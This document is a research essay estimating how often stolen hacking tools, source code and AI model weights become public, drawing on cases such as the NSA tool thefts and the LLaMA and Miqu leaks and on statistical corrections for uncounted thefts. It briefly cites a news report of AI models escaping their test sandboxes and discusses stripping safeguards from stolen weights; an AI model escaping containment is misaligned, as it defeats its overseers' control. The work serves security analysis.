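In May 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that an espionage group had used NSA tools more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Buckeye is Symantec's name for the group, which other companies call APT3 or Gothic Panda and link to China. On 31 March 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It used a version of DoublePulsar, a program that lets hackers return to a computer they have broken into. The Shadow Brokers first announced that they had tools four and a half months after these attacks.

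Symantec dated this use from the attacks themselves. It attributed the attack to Buckeye because the group's known malware delivered the new tool. Unlike the DoublePulsar that later became public, Buckeye's variant could attack newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which the tool's original developers may have added. Buckeye therefore probably did not get it from the Shadow Brokers' collection.

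Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye had recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and built its own version from the recording. The company thought it less likely that Buckeye had found a badly secured NSA server or that an insider had given it the tools. The group never used the NSA's program for managing exploits, which suggests that it had only a few of the agency's exploits. CERT-EU (2019), which helps protect the EU institutions' computers, said only that the group "may have used" an NSA tool.

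Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using the tools until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye was still active or had passed the tools to another group.

Check Point's discovery concerned APT31, another group that researchers link to China. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had found an exploit, which Check Point calls Jian, and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31. Itkin and Cohen later searched for other programs containing an unusual table from Jian, hoping to find more work by the same developers. They found NSA tools from the Shadow Brokers' release.

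Jian and one of the NSA exploits contained the same arbitrary details, including a pair of characters that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so one was almost certainly copied from the other. To find out which, the researchers looked for signs that a programmer had not understood the code. Jian included instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA exploit included them because it shared a component with a different exploit that did work on Windows 2000, but someone writing Jian from scratch would have had no use for them. A message left in Jian also seemed to describe the wrong kind of flaw.

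The dates in the files support this. A compiled program usually carries the date it was built. The NSA's version is dated 2013, the exploit inside Jian October 2014, and Jian's outer layer May 2015. A programmer can fake such dates, but Lockheed Martin reported Jian before Microsoft's fix in March 2017, so APT31 must have had the exploit before its public release in April even if the dates are false. If the dates are genuine, APT31 had it about two and a half years before that release.

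APT31 probably had the NSA's actual files, because Jian drew on both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the exploit. Itkin and Cohen could not tell whether APT31 captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, found them on some other network that both were watching, or took them by breaking into the NSA's own systems. It is also unclear whom APT31 attacked. Itkin and Cohen thought Lockheed Martin's report hinted at an American target, but a source told The Hacker News (2021) that the company had found the flaw on a third party's network.

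Researchers could recognise the NSA's work in Chinese malware only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Even then, the two discoveries came more than three years after Buckeye's first known attack and more than six years after the date on APT31's exploit. Without the public release, researchers would probably still think Jian was a Chinese invention. If other groups copied NSA tools that have never become public, researchers may have no way to tell, which makes private thefts harder to count.

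At least three parties therefore obtained some of the same agency's tools, apparently by different routes. The tools became public even though only one of these parties published them. The risk of publication grows with the number of separate thieves, as it does with the number of holders of a shared model. If each of three thieves independently has a 20 percent chance of publishing a secret, the chance that at least one publishes it is 49 percent. A forecaster has to consider how many people might steal a secret as well as how often a thief publishes.

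### Vault 7, Hacking Team and FireEye

In March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers' main release, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on such tools at the agency, had copied the material in the spring of 2016. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge after quarrels with colleagues and managers. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes, including possessing child abuse images.

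Vault 7 gave other hackers less to use than the Shadow Brokers leak did, because WikiLeaks held back most of the working code and published mainly manuals and internal notes. No attack on the scale of WannaCry is known to have come from Vault 7. Cisco used the published documents to find a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its network equipment.

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In July 2015 an intruder released about 400 gigabytes of its files, including its source code and its employees' emails. A hacker called Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and objected to the company's work for repressive governments. The emails were the most useful files for exposing that work because they showed who the customers were. But the files also contained exploits, and within days criminals were using one that targeted Adobe Flash. Adobe released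 a fix three days after the leak.

The American security company FireEye announced in December 2020 that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. The thieves had got in through the same SolarWinds software that let Russian hackers into Microsoft. FireEye responded by publishing more than 300 ways to detect or block the tools, and said that none of the tools relied on a zero-day. The thieves are not known to have published anything. The detection methods would have made the tools easier to spot, and therefore less useful to a spy and less interesting to the public.

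### The Trenchant executive

Peter Williams, whose thefts led to American sanctions on a Russian broker, was the general manager of Trenchant. The company is part of the defence contractor L3Harris and develops exploits for the American government and its allies. Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025).

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he took eight exploit components over three years and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, an average of at most $500,000 each. He admitted costing his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

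Williams signed contracts with the broker, which paid him for each sale and promised further payments for support. These terms gave him a continuing reason to keep the tools secret, because if they had become public, software makers would have fixed the flaws and left him nothing to support.

Prosecutors did not name the buyer, but details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero, CyberScoop reported. The firm advertises that it sells to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. The US Treasury said the firm had resold the tools Williams stole to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk. The tools therefore had limited circulation. A broker can sell the same exploit several times, but each new customer makes it more likely that somebody will notice an attack and get the flaw fixed.

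### iPhone exploit kits, 2025 and 2026

Hacking tools can spread from one group to another without anyone posting them online, as a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for versions of the iPhone's software released between 2019 and 2023. In February 2025, Google found a customer of a surveillance company using parts of the kit. By that summer, suspected Russian spies were using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on many fake financial websites to steal from people's cryptocurrency wallets.

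The kit went from highly targeted spying to indiscriminate theft within a year. Google could not establish how it had changed hands, but suspected a market for "second hand" exploits. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple had fixed one of the flaws it exploited, but the criminals could still rob people who had not updated their phones.

Coruna's origin is uncertain too. The security company iVerify noticed similarities to earlier tools by hackers affiliated with the American government, according to The Hacker News (2026). Kaspersky (2026) found that Coruna was an updated version of software behind Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023. Neither finding establishes that Coruna was stolen from a government or connects it to Williams. His buyer's resale could explain how Russians obtained Coruna, but a surveillance company's customer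 could also have passed it on.

Another iPhone kit, DarkSword, did become public. When Google described it in March 2026, several groups were already using it, including the suspected Russian spies who had used Coruna. About a week later, somebody put a version on GitHub. *'Darksword' exploit just went global* (Tom's Guide) says the person seems to have captured it during an attack, and cites a report that it would work "out of the box". Jungco (2026) explains in *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* that the earlier attacks had needed hacked websites and coordinated infrastructure, so the leak made the kit available to much less capable attackers.

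Leaks of state hacking tools are rare. *Three lessons from DarkSword* (Pazukhin and Avraham, 2026) calls the DarkSword kit "government-grade" and says that outsiders almost never see the full source code of such a kit. The term describes the kit's quality, and it is not clear that any state made it. DarkSword is therefore better evidence about how private tools leak than about thefts from intelligence services.

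Exploits are unusually hard to keep private, because using one often means sending at least part of it to the victim. Buckeye probably learned from an attack it observed, APT31 may have done so, and the person who posted DarkSword apparently did too. Someone who steals model weights doesn't face this problem, because they can run the model on their own computers and show other people only its answers.

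### What the thieves wanted

| Tools | Taken by | Likely motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's files | Phineas Fisher, by their own account | Political protest | Public, 2015 |
| NSA tools | The Shadow Brokers, or whoever supplied them | Money by their own account, a threat by Schneier's | Public, 2016–17 |
| An NSA exploit | APT31 | Espionage | Private use until detected |
| An NSA backdoor | Buckeye | Espionage | Private use, possibly passed on |
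| CIA documents and tools | Joshua Schulte | Grievance | Public, from 2017 |
| FireEye's testing tools | State-backed hackers | Espionage | None known to be public |
| Trenchant's exploits | Peter Williams | Money | Sold to a broker, then resold |

Schulte and Phineas Fisher both wanted to hurt the organisations they stole from, and publication did that directly. A private sale might have damaged the CIA's operations just as much, but few people would have known. The spies wanted to keep the tools secret, because the tools helped them only while their targets were unprepared.

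Williams sold to a buyer who dealt in exploits and could keep the purchase secret. The Shadow Brokers advertised publicly, found no one to pay their price and gave the tools away. They may have held the auction to attract attention, without ever expecting a sale. But a thief who does want money can also end up publishing what they stole, either because there is no longer a sale to protect or to show that future threats are serious.

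### How fast attackers and defenders reacted

Attackers quickly use published exploits. Criminals used Hacking Team's Flash exploit within days of its leak. WannaCry began 28 days after the Shadow Brokers released their Windows exploits, and NotPetya began 74 days after. *DarkSword Malware* (Schneier, 2026) reported in May that people were using the leaked DarkSword kit more broadly, less than two months after it appeared. Attackers may have started using some of these tools even sooner, because quiet break-ins take longer to discover than worldwide outbreaks.

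Software makers also learned from the publication what to fix. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed several flaws, including one that Buckeye had been using for almost a year. On 9 May, it fixed another flaw from the NSA's collection without announcing it, apparently in response to the release. Itkin and Cohen, who found this fix years later, knew of no earlier public mention of the exploit. If the Shadow Brokers had kept everything to themselves, the NSA, APT31 and Buckeye could have continued using such flaws against people who had no way to protect themselves.

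A fix protects only the people who install it. When DarkSword leaked, Apple's newest iPhone software was already safe from it, but iVerify estimated that about 270 million devices were still vulnerable, according to Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*. The number of actual victims is unknown.

A published AI model would lead to fewer repairs of this kind. Software makers can make an exploit useless by fixing the particular flaws it depends on. They could also fix flaws that criminals found with a stolen model, but the criminals could use the model to look for more.

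## What separates thefts that became public from those that did not

Two groups linked to China kept the NSA's hacking tools to themselves, while the Shadow Brokers published tools from the same agency. Comparing these cases gives some idea of why only some thieves publish what they steal.

The table covers 32 thefts, and a row with several names counts as several thefts. An insider is an employee of the owner, and a lawful holder is an outsider to whom the owner gave a copy. The table leaves out accidental publications and thefts supported only by the thieves' own claims, such as the one from Vodafone. It also leaves out game code known mainly from the volunteers' list, because games usually get onto that list by becoming available. Including those games would add about ten publications and two cases of limited circulation.

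| Kind of thief | Material | Taken by | Likely motive | Outcome | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist or activist | *Half-Life 2* | Axel Gembe | Curiosity, bragging | Public | About 3 weeks |
| Hobbyist or activist | Cisco IOS | A 16-year-old, prosecutors alleged | Proof of the break-in | Public in part | 2–3 days |
| Hobbyist or activist | Hacking Team's files | Phineas Fisher, by their own account | Protest | Public | Unknown |
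| Hobbyist or activist | NovelAI's models | An anonymous 4chan user | Unknown, possibly protest | Public | Under a week |
| Extortion group | Symantec pcAnywhere | Unknown hackers; an extortionist had it later | Money | Public | 5–6 years |
| Extortion group | Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft (2022), Globant | Lapsus$ | Notoriety, various demands | Public, Nvidia in part | Under 5 weeks for Nvidia |
| Extortion group | *Grand Theft Auto V* | Lapsus$ | Money | Private trade, then public | 15 months |
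| Extortion group | T-Mobile, SASCAR | Lapsus$ | Unknown | Private | No release known |
| Extortion group | Checkmarx | TeamPCP, by one account | Unknown | Public | Unknown |
| Extortion group | Mistral AI, GitHub | TeamPCP | Money | Unknown | No release known |
| Insider | Apple iBoot | An employee | Helping friends' research | Public | 1–2 years |
| Insider | CIA tools | Joshua Schulte | Grievance | Public, mostly documents | About 1 year |
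| Insider | Google's chip files | Linwei Ding | His own company | Private | No release known |
| Insider | Trenchant's exploits | Peter Williams | Money | Limited circulation | No release known |
| State | Google (2009), Microsoft (2020), FireEye, F5 | Suspected state hackers | Espionage | Private, as far as known | No release known |
| State | An NSA exploit and an NSA backdoor | APT31 and Buckeye | Espionage | Private | Neither group published |
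| Lawful holder | LLaMA | Probably an approved researcher | Unknown | Public | At most 6 days |
| Lawful holder | Miqu | A customer's employee | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Public | Unknown |
| Lawful holder | SDXL 0.9 | Probably a tester | Unknown | Public | A few weeks |
| Lawful holder | Part of Windows 10 | Probably someone at a hardware maker | Unknown | Public | Unknown |
| Unidentified | Windows NT 4.0 and 2000 | Unknown, probably from Mainsoft | Unknown | Public | At most 3½ years |
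| Unidentified | Windows XP and Server 2003 | Unknown | Unknown | Public | "Many years", by an anonymous claim |
| Unidentified | NSA tools | The Shadow Brokers or their source | Money or a threat | Public | About 3 years, by Schneier's guess |

The totals differ sharply between the groups:

| Kind of thief | Public | Limited circulation | Private | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist or activist | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
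| Extortion group | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Insider | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| State | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Lawful holder | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unidentified | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 32 |

The table includes only documented cases, so its counts can't be generalized to all cases. For example, it leaves out the many researchers who received LLaMA and never passed it on. Correcting for private thefts that nobody has counted is a separate problem.

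In the ten cases where the delay is reasonably clear, it was either under six weeks (six cases) or about a year or longer (four cases). A stolen model with a six-month lead would keep most of that lead after six weeks and none of it after a year.

### Four possible explanations

The thief's motive explains a good deal of the difference. All six thefts for espionage stayed private, while Phineas Fisher, who wanted to expose Hacking Team, published its files. But the thief's motive doesn't determine what someone else will do with the files. According to eTeknix's *Hacker Apologises for 2003's Half-Life 2 Leak*, Gembe, who stole the game's code, said he never made it public himself. He said he passed it to someone else, partly to brag, and that person released it. In at least four of the 20 publications, including this one, someone other than the original thief put the files online.

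Whether a thief wanted money is an especially poor predictor of whether a theft became public. Williams sold his exploits quietly, while the *Grand Theft Auto V* code ended up free for anyone. Jacobs reported in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* that when TeamPCP advertised GitHub's code, it said it was not seeking a ransom and offered samples to interested buyers. TeamPCP had threatened to give Mistral's code away if nobody bought it.

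Stolen code or models are also more likely to become public when more people have a copy, though one person who wants to publish is enough. Five friends kept the iBoot code to themselves for about a year before one of them let it out. As far as anyone knows, a single thief published the NovelAI models within days.

Sella Nevo, main author of RAND's report on protecting weights, doubted that any head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they are 98 percent sure would not steal the weights (interview with Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). Even with 50 such employees, the chance that at least one steals them is just under two thirds. Nevo calls this the chance of a leak, but he names bribery and blackmail among the possible causes. A bribed employee would hand the weights to whoever paid the bribe, and that party may want to keep them secret.

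Whether the public can use stolen material seems to affect how far it spreads after a leak more than whether it leaks at all. Thousands of people could run NovelAI's models at home, and they kept the torrent available. Almost nobody could make anything from Google's chip files, and no one is known to have posted them. But Windows code became public in 2004 even though, in Microsoft's view, nobody could build a working system from it. Someone can post code out of passing interest, but people need a lasting reason to keep sharing it. Tom's Hardware reported that the 4chan thread with the Windows XP code was open for just four hours, but thought the code had already spread too widely for Microsoft to stop it.

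Finally, some material is valuable only while few people have it, which gives a thief a reason to keep it secret. Williams's payments depended on keeping his exploits secret. But the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploits, even though the exploits lost much of their value as a result. The difference may be that Williams had found a buyer and the Shadow Brokers had not. A thief who can neither use nor sell stolen material loses little by publishing it.

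This last version accounts for eight of the ten thefts in the table that are known not to have ended in public release, namely the six state thefts and those by Ding and by Williams. The exceptions are T-Mobile, where Lapsus$ lost its only copy, and SASCAR, where nobody knows the reason. This version also fits the hobbyists and the lawful holders, few of whom had any obvious way to profit from secrecy. But it was drawn from these same cases, so the good fit proves little. The table also can't distinguish it from an explanation based on motive, because spies both want secrecy and know how to use it.

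### What stolen weights are worth to a thief

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he says he wrote hastily, Dave Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model wouldn't be profitable. He says a state such as Russia has too few processors, and runs them at too small a scale, to match OpenAI's prices. He allows one exception, for an unreleased model that is better value than anything on the market. Even then, he expects the owner to release its best model and undercut the thief, although he says corporate bureaucracy might slow the owner down.

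Suppose, using invented prices, that producing a million words costs the owner $1 and the thief $1.50, and that the owner charges $4 to recover what it spent on training. The thief has no training costs to recover and can charge $2. The owner can then lower its price to $1.40, which still covers the cost of running the model, and the thief would lose money on every sale if it matched that price. The argument depends on the thief having higher running costs and on the owner being willing to give up most of its profit.

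By contrast, *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in use, warns that a competitor could serve stolen weights "at negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the developer's advantage. That would be more plausible for a large cloud company that can run the model as cheaply as its owner, but such a company has customers and assets to lose and would have to offer the model openly. Banerjee points out that a developer could watermark its model with a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious service.

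Running a model is also expensive enough that criminals try to make other people pay for it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who look for models that others have left open to the internet. Such attackers might rather use a model that is already running than steal the weights and find hardware for them.

Selling the weights themselves might bring in more. Banerjee thinks another state might pay over $100 million, but he doubts the weights would be worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind. The buyer would also learn little about how to build the next model, since weights reveal a model's design but not much about how the developer trained it. But a thief capable of taking the weights has probably taken the training secrets as well.

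Others put the value higher. Nevo said in 2024 that stolen models might advance an attacker by years, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that rivals could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. This seems to conflict with the progress of open-weight models, at least for a model that is already on sale. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. That is a single test, and Moonshot has an interest in praising its own model. But a smaller gap between open and closed models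 makes stolen weights less valuable to a buyer, so a thief gives up less by publishing them.

An unreleased model could be worth far more. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times faster, so that a ten-month programme takes two months. A country that was behind could use the model to overtake its rivals, but would lose that advantage if everyone had it, so a capable thief would probably be least willing to share the most valuable weights.

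Weights are also valuable to somebody who wants to do harm. A thief can train away a model's safeguards and use the model for surveillance or to help make weapons. Nevo worries about this more than about economic competition, because such a model stays dangerous after better ones appear. The thief doesn't need to publish the model to do this, but an accomplice or a customer might publish it.

### Why somebody would publish anyway

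Ideology is the clearest reason to give away a leading model. Banerjee considers whether activists who believe in open AI would publish one on principle. The person who posted the Windows XP code gave a similar reason, saying it was evil to hoard information. Someone with such beliefs might even see a model's high commercial value as a reason to publish it.

A lagging rival or a resentful employee could also publish a stolen model to sabotage its owner. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish one because their diplomatic relations would suffer if the world knew they had stolen an American model. Uploading it anonymously would reduce this risk, but the owner would recognise the model and investigators would look for the thief.

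Some hackers just want to impress people. Nevo says less capable attackers usually want money, but that hacking for fun or because it is cool is also surprisingly common. Few hacks would impress other hackers more than stealing a leading model. But a thief could prove the theft without releasing everything, as Cisco's intruder apparently did with a small sample of code.

Very large models are less satisfying to leak to the public because of the hardware needed to run them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the resources for using even openly released frontier models are concentrated among well-resourced actors. The largest Llama 3.1 model needs eleven data-centre processors. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $16,000 a month. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a thousand people sharing one server would each pay about $16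 a month. A shared server would be easier to shut down than a thousand home computers, because the model's owner could complain to the company renting out the processors.

### Who could reach the weights, and what they would probably do

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which Nevo describes by their resources. Amateurs spend up to about $1,000 and a few days on an attack, and professional individuals spend up to $10,000 and several weeks. The third class covers crime syndicates, with budgets of up to $1 million, and insiders. The fourth class is ordinary operations by the most capable states, which may involve hundreds of people and $10 million. The fifth is those states' top-priority operations, which may involve thousands of people and $1 billion.

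A state could plausibly steal the weights of a leading model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. A state would probably keep the weights for its own agencies and companies, as all six states in the table apparently did with what they took. It would have the most reason to do so if nobody else could get the model.

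Extortion groups are a less certain threat. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, according to the same report, but others have made no public commitment on security. A commitment also doesn't guarantee protection. TeamPCP's malware reached Mistral's code and GitHub's internal repositories (about 3,800 by GitHub's own count, according to Jacobs), but no one has shown that the group got a leading model's weights. A group that stole such weights would probably demand payment from the owner first and then look for a buyer. If neither paid, it might publish the weights to make its next threat more credible.

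Hobbyists would be the most likely to publish what they stole, but they are also the least likely to get in. Banerjee considers a theft by unskilled attackers very unlikely unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending. There are some signs of such a shift. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reported that security researchers had used one company's model to get into another's code. However, these researchers were professionals, and the reported access was to a code repository, not to model weights.

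Few outsiders lawfully hold a copy of a closed model. The main ones are cloud companies that run it for the developer, and they would risk losing a lot of business by leaking it. Individual employees have less to lose, as the Miqu leak showed. A hacker who can't get into the developer's network may also be able to get into a cloud company's.

Insiders at the developer are the thieves most likely to have both access to the weights and a wish to publish them. An insider with a business plan like Ding's would probably keep the weights, and one working for a bribe would deliver them to whoever paid it. But an insider with a grievance or a belief in open AI could post them before anyone offered money to prevent it.

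## Estimating the rate when private thefts go uncounted

Of the 32 documented thefts compared above, 20 ended in public release, 10 did not, as far as anyone knows, and two are unresolved. Without those two, 67 percent became public. That figure would hold for thefts in general only if outsiders learned of private thefts as readily as public ones, which is very unlikely.

Let P be the number of public releases on a list and D the number of known thefts that stayed private or in limited circulation. The naive publication rate is P/(P + D). If outsiders learn of only a share d of the private thefts, the total number of private thefts is D/d, and the corrected rate is P/(P + D/d).

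Suppose a list has 40 public releases and 20 known private thefts. The naive publication rate is 40/60, or 67 percent. If only 20 percent of private thefts are detected, the 20 known ones imply a total of 100, and the publication rate falls to 40/140, or 29 percent. If only 5 percent are detected, they imply a total of 400, and the rate falls to 40/440, or 9 percent.

Nobody can work out d from the list, because it omits the private thefts that never came to light. Twenty known private thefts could be half of 40 or 1 percent of 2,000. A longer list compiled in the same way would have the same problem.

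The formula can also give the wrong total when detection rates differ between thieves. Suppose outsiders learn of half the private thefts by amateurs and 2 percent of those by spies, and a list of known thefts has five of each. Dividing each count by its own detection rate gives 10 amateur thefts and 250 spy thefts, or 260 in total. Dividing all ten known thefts by the average of the two rates, 26 percent, gives only about 38.

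When no private thefts are known, the formula gives a publication rate of 100 percent whatever d is. This is the case for the hobbyists and activists in the comparison, all four of whom published what they stole. If another 20 such people had kept what they stole private, the real rate would be 4 in 24, or 17 percent. If each of those 20 thefts had a 5 percent chance of becoming known, there would be a 36 percent chance that outsiders had heard of none of them.

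### How often private thefts come to light

Measuring a detection rate directly requires seeing the thieves' own records. In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the control panel that Hive, a ransomware group, used for its attacks, and for the next seven months it could identify the group's victims. FBI director Christopher Wray said in Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023) that only about 20 percent of them had reported to law enforcement.

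This figure is probably too high for quiet thefts of code. Hive locked its victims' files and demanded money, so the victims knew about the attack. A company may never notice that somebody has copied its code. A report to the police also may not become public. On the other hand, most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). A large software company has better security staff and may have to tell its investors about a theft.

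The detection rate for quiet thefts, d, is roughly the chance that the victim notices multiplied by the chance that outsiders then hear about it. If companies noticed half of these thefts and outsiders heard about one in five of those, d would be 10 percent. This calculation leaves out thefts that outsiders discover without the victim's help, as KrebsOnSecurity did when it obtained Lapsus$'s messages.

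*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before detection was 14 days in the intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. With a median of 122 days, and if the risk of discovery were the same every day, a spy who left after 30 days would have had a 16 percent chance of being noticed by then. The real chance is probably lower, because the median covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found. A company may still discover an intrusion after the intruder leaves, but only if it has kept the traces.

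The standard period for keeping activity logs is 90 days, according to Kutscher, but the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for a year or more. If the logs no longer show what the intruders copied, the case will be listed as a break-in rather than a theft, if it is listed at all.

Some private thefts will come to light late. In 2025 Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. A list compiled today is therefore missing some recent private thefts that a list compiled in 2030 will include.

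AI companies may have little obligation to tell the public about thefts. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the state's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The article is about models that escaped their test systems, but by its account of the law, a theft of weights that hurt nobody would not have to be reported either.

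None of this evidence measures the detection rate for stolen code or models. A rate of 5 to 20 percent seems reasonable for quiet thefts, but that is a judgement, and the rate for thefts by intelligence services could be well below 5 percent.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a pond by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later catching some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With n1 fish in the first catch, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m. The same formula can be used to estimate the total number of crimes, with two lists of crimes in place of the two catches.

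In the Netherlands, for example, victims reported 65 ransomware attacks to the police in 2025, firms that help victims recover handled 40, and 13 attacks were on both lists, according to *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*, an annual summary from the national cyber security centre (NCSC). The formula gives an estimate of 65 × 40 / 13 = 200 attacks, although the two lists together contain only 92. For 2024, NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025) gives 101 police reports, 45 cases handled by recovery firms and an overlap of 25, for an estimate of 182. Known attacks therefore fell by about a quarter, from 121 to 92, while the estimate rose by a tenth. That rise could easily be chance, since an overlap of 15 in 2025 instead of 13 would have lowered the estimate to 173.

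The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more or less likely to be on the other. If recovery firms encourage their clients to go to the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with three lists, which allows for some dependence between them: police reports, a leading recovery firm's cases, and ransomware groups' leak sites. It estimates that from 2019 to 2022 there were 138 attacks on Dutch companies with more than 250 employees and 219 on companies with 51 to 250. About 40 percent of these attacks were on at least one list. The abstract gives this as the share reported to the police, but that share is about 35 percent according to the paper's own counts. The paper also mentions a ransomware variant that only 2 to 5 percent of victims reported to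 the police.

These data come closest to a measured publication rate. Of the 57 known attacks on large companies, 19 (33 percent) appeared on a leak site. Those 19 make up 14 percent of the estimated 138 attacks, a total that includes hidden ones. For medium-sized companies, the share falls from 24 percent to 10 percent. Including hidden attacks cuts the rate by more than half, even though victims can hardly overlook this kind of crime.

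The percentages themselves don't apply to source code, because an entry on a leak site might not include code, and some ransomware attackers steal nothing. There seems to be no published estimate of how often stolen source code or AI models become public.

Applying capture–recapture to lists of known leaks would not show how many thefts there were in total. Suppose there have been 100 thefts, of which 40 became public and 60 stayed secret. One researcher's list has 32 of the public leaks, another's has 30, and 24 are on both. The formula gives 32 × 30 / 24 = 40, which is the number of public leaks. It misses the 60 secret thefts because they had no chance of being on either list. If the researchers took 40 as the total number of thefts, they would wrongly conclude that every theft becomes public.

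Researchers could instead estimate the total from two lists of private thefts, such as court cases and security companies' reports, by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of thefts that appear on both. But if there were 400 private thefts and each list independently included 5 percent of them, each list would have 20 thefts and the two would share about one. The estimate would be 400 with one shared theft, 200 with two, and undefined with none. Court cases and security companies' reports also tend to cover different kinds of thieves, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high.

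The same difficulty may affect estimates for small firms. Meurs and colleagues estimated 2,373 attacks on Dutch companies with up to 50 employees, from 332 known ones, but judged the result inflated and unreliable. The NCSC says its sources show only 10 to 15 percent of attacks on smaller businesses, but it cites an earlier version of the same research, so that figure deserves similar caution.

### Public leaks that nobody lists

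Researchers miss some public leaks too, which makes the publication rate look lower than it is. If Apple's iBoot code had appeared only on Reddit, where hardly anyone noticed it, the theft might not be on any list.

Let r be the share of public releases that a list includes. The corrected rate is then (P/r) / (P/r + D/d). In the example with 40 public releases and 20 known private thefts, suppose r is 50 percent and d is 20 percent. The true totals are then 80 public releases and 100 private thefts, so the publication rate is 44 percent, instead of the 29 percent that results from correcting only the private thefts. If r and d are equal, they cancel out and the naive rate is correct, however incomplete the list.

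Ransomware groups' leak sites could contain many such uncounted releases. The database behind the Dutch figures lists more than 12,000 victims worldwide, named by 134 groups between January 2019 and March 2024. If 2 percent of those entries, an invented figure, led to an archive with the victim's own source code, that would be 240 public releases, twelve times as many as in the comparison of 32 thefts. Nobody seems to have checked the archives for code.

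For leaked flagship AI models, r is probably close to 100 percent. For obscure business software, it might not be much higher than d.

### Thefts that may still be published

Counting every theft that is private today as permanently private also makes the rate too low. Researchers can correct for this with survival analysis, which doctors use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. They estimate the chance of publication in each year from the thefts they could observe during that year, then combine the years.

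Here is an invented example with 20 thefts:

| Year after the theft | Still private at the start | Published that year | Too recent to follow further | Chance of being private at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 8 | 4 | 12/20 = 60% |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 2 | 60% × 6/8 = 45% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 0 | 45% × 3/4 = 34% |

By the end, 11 of the 20 thefts, or 55 percent, have become public, but six of the others have had less than three years to leak. Dropping those six gives 11 of 14, or 79 percent, which is too high because it ignores the time they stayed private. The survival estimate includes that time and gives a 66 percent chance that a theft becomes public within three years.

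The calculation assumes that recent thefts will become public at the same rate as older ones. That might be wrong for AI models if the thieves change, for example because better security keeps out hobbyists but not states.

A more serious problem is that many thefts become known only through publication of the stolen material. Thieves took Symantec's source code in 2006, but outsiders learned of the theft almost six years later, about a month before the code appeared. Treating the theft as if researchers had followed it since 2006 would bias the estimate, because the data omit similar thefts from that year that outsiders never learned of. To avoid this bias, researchers should follow each theft only from the date outsiders learn of it.

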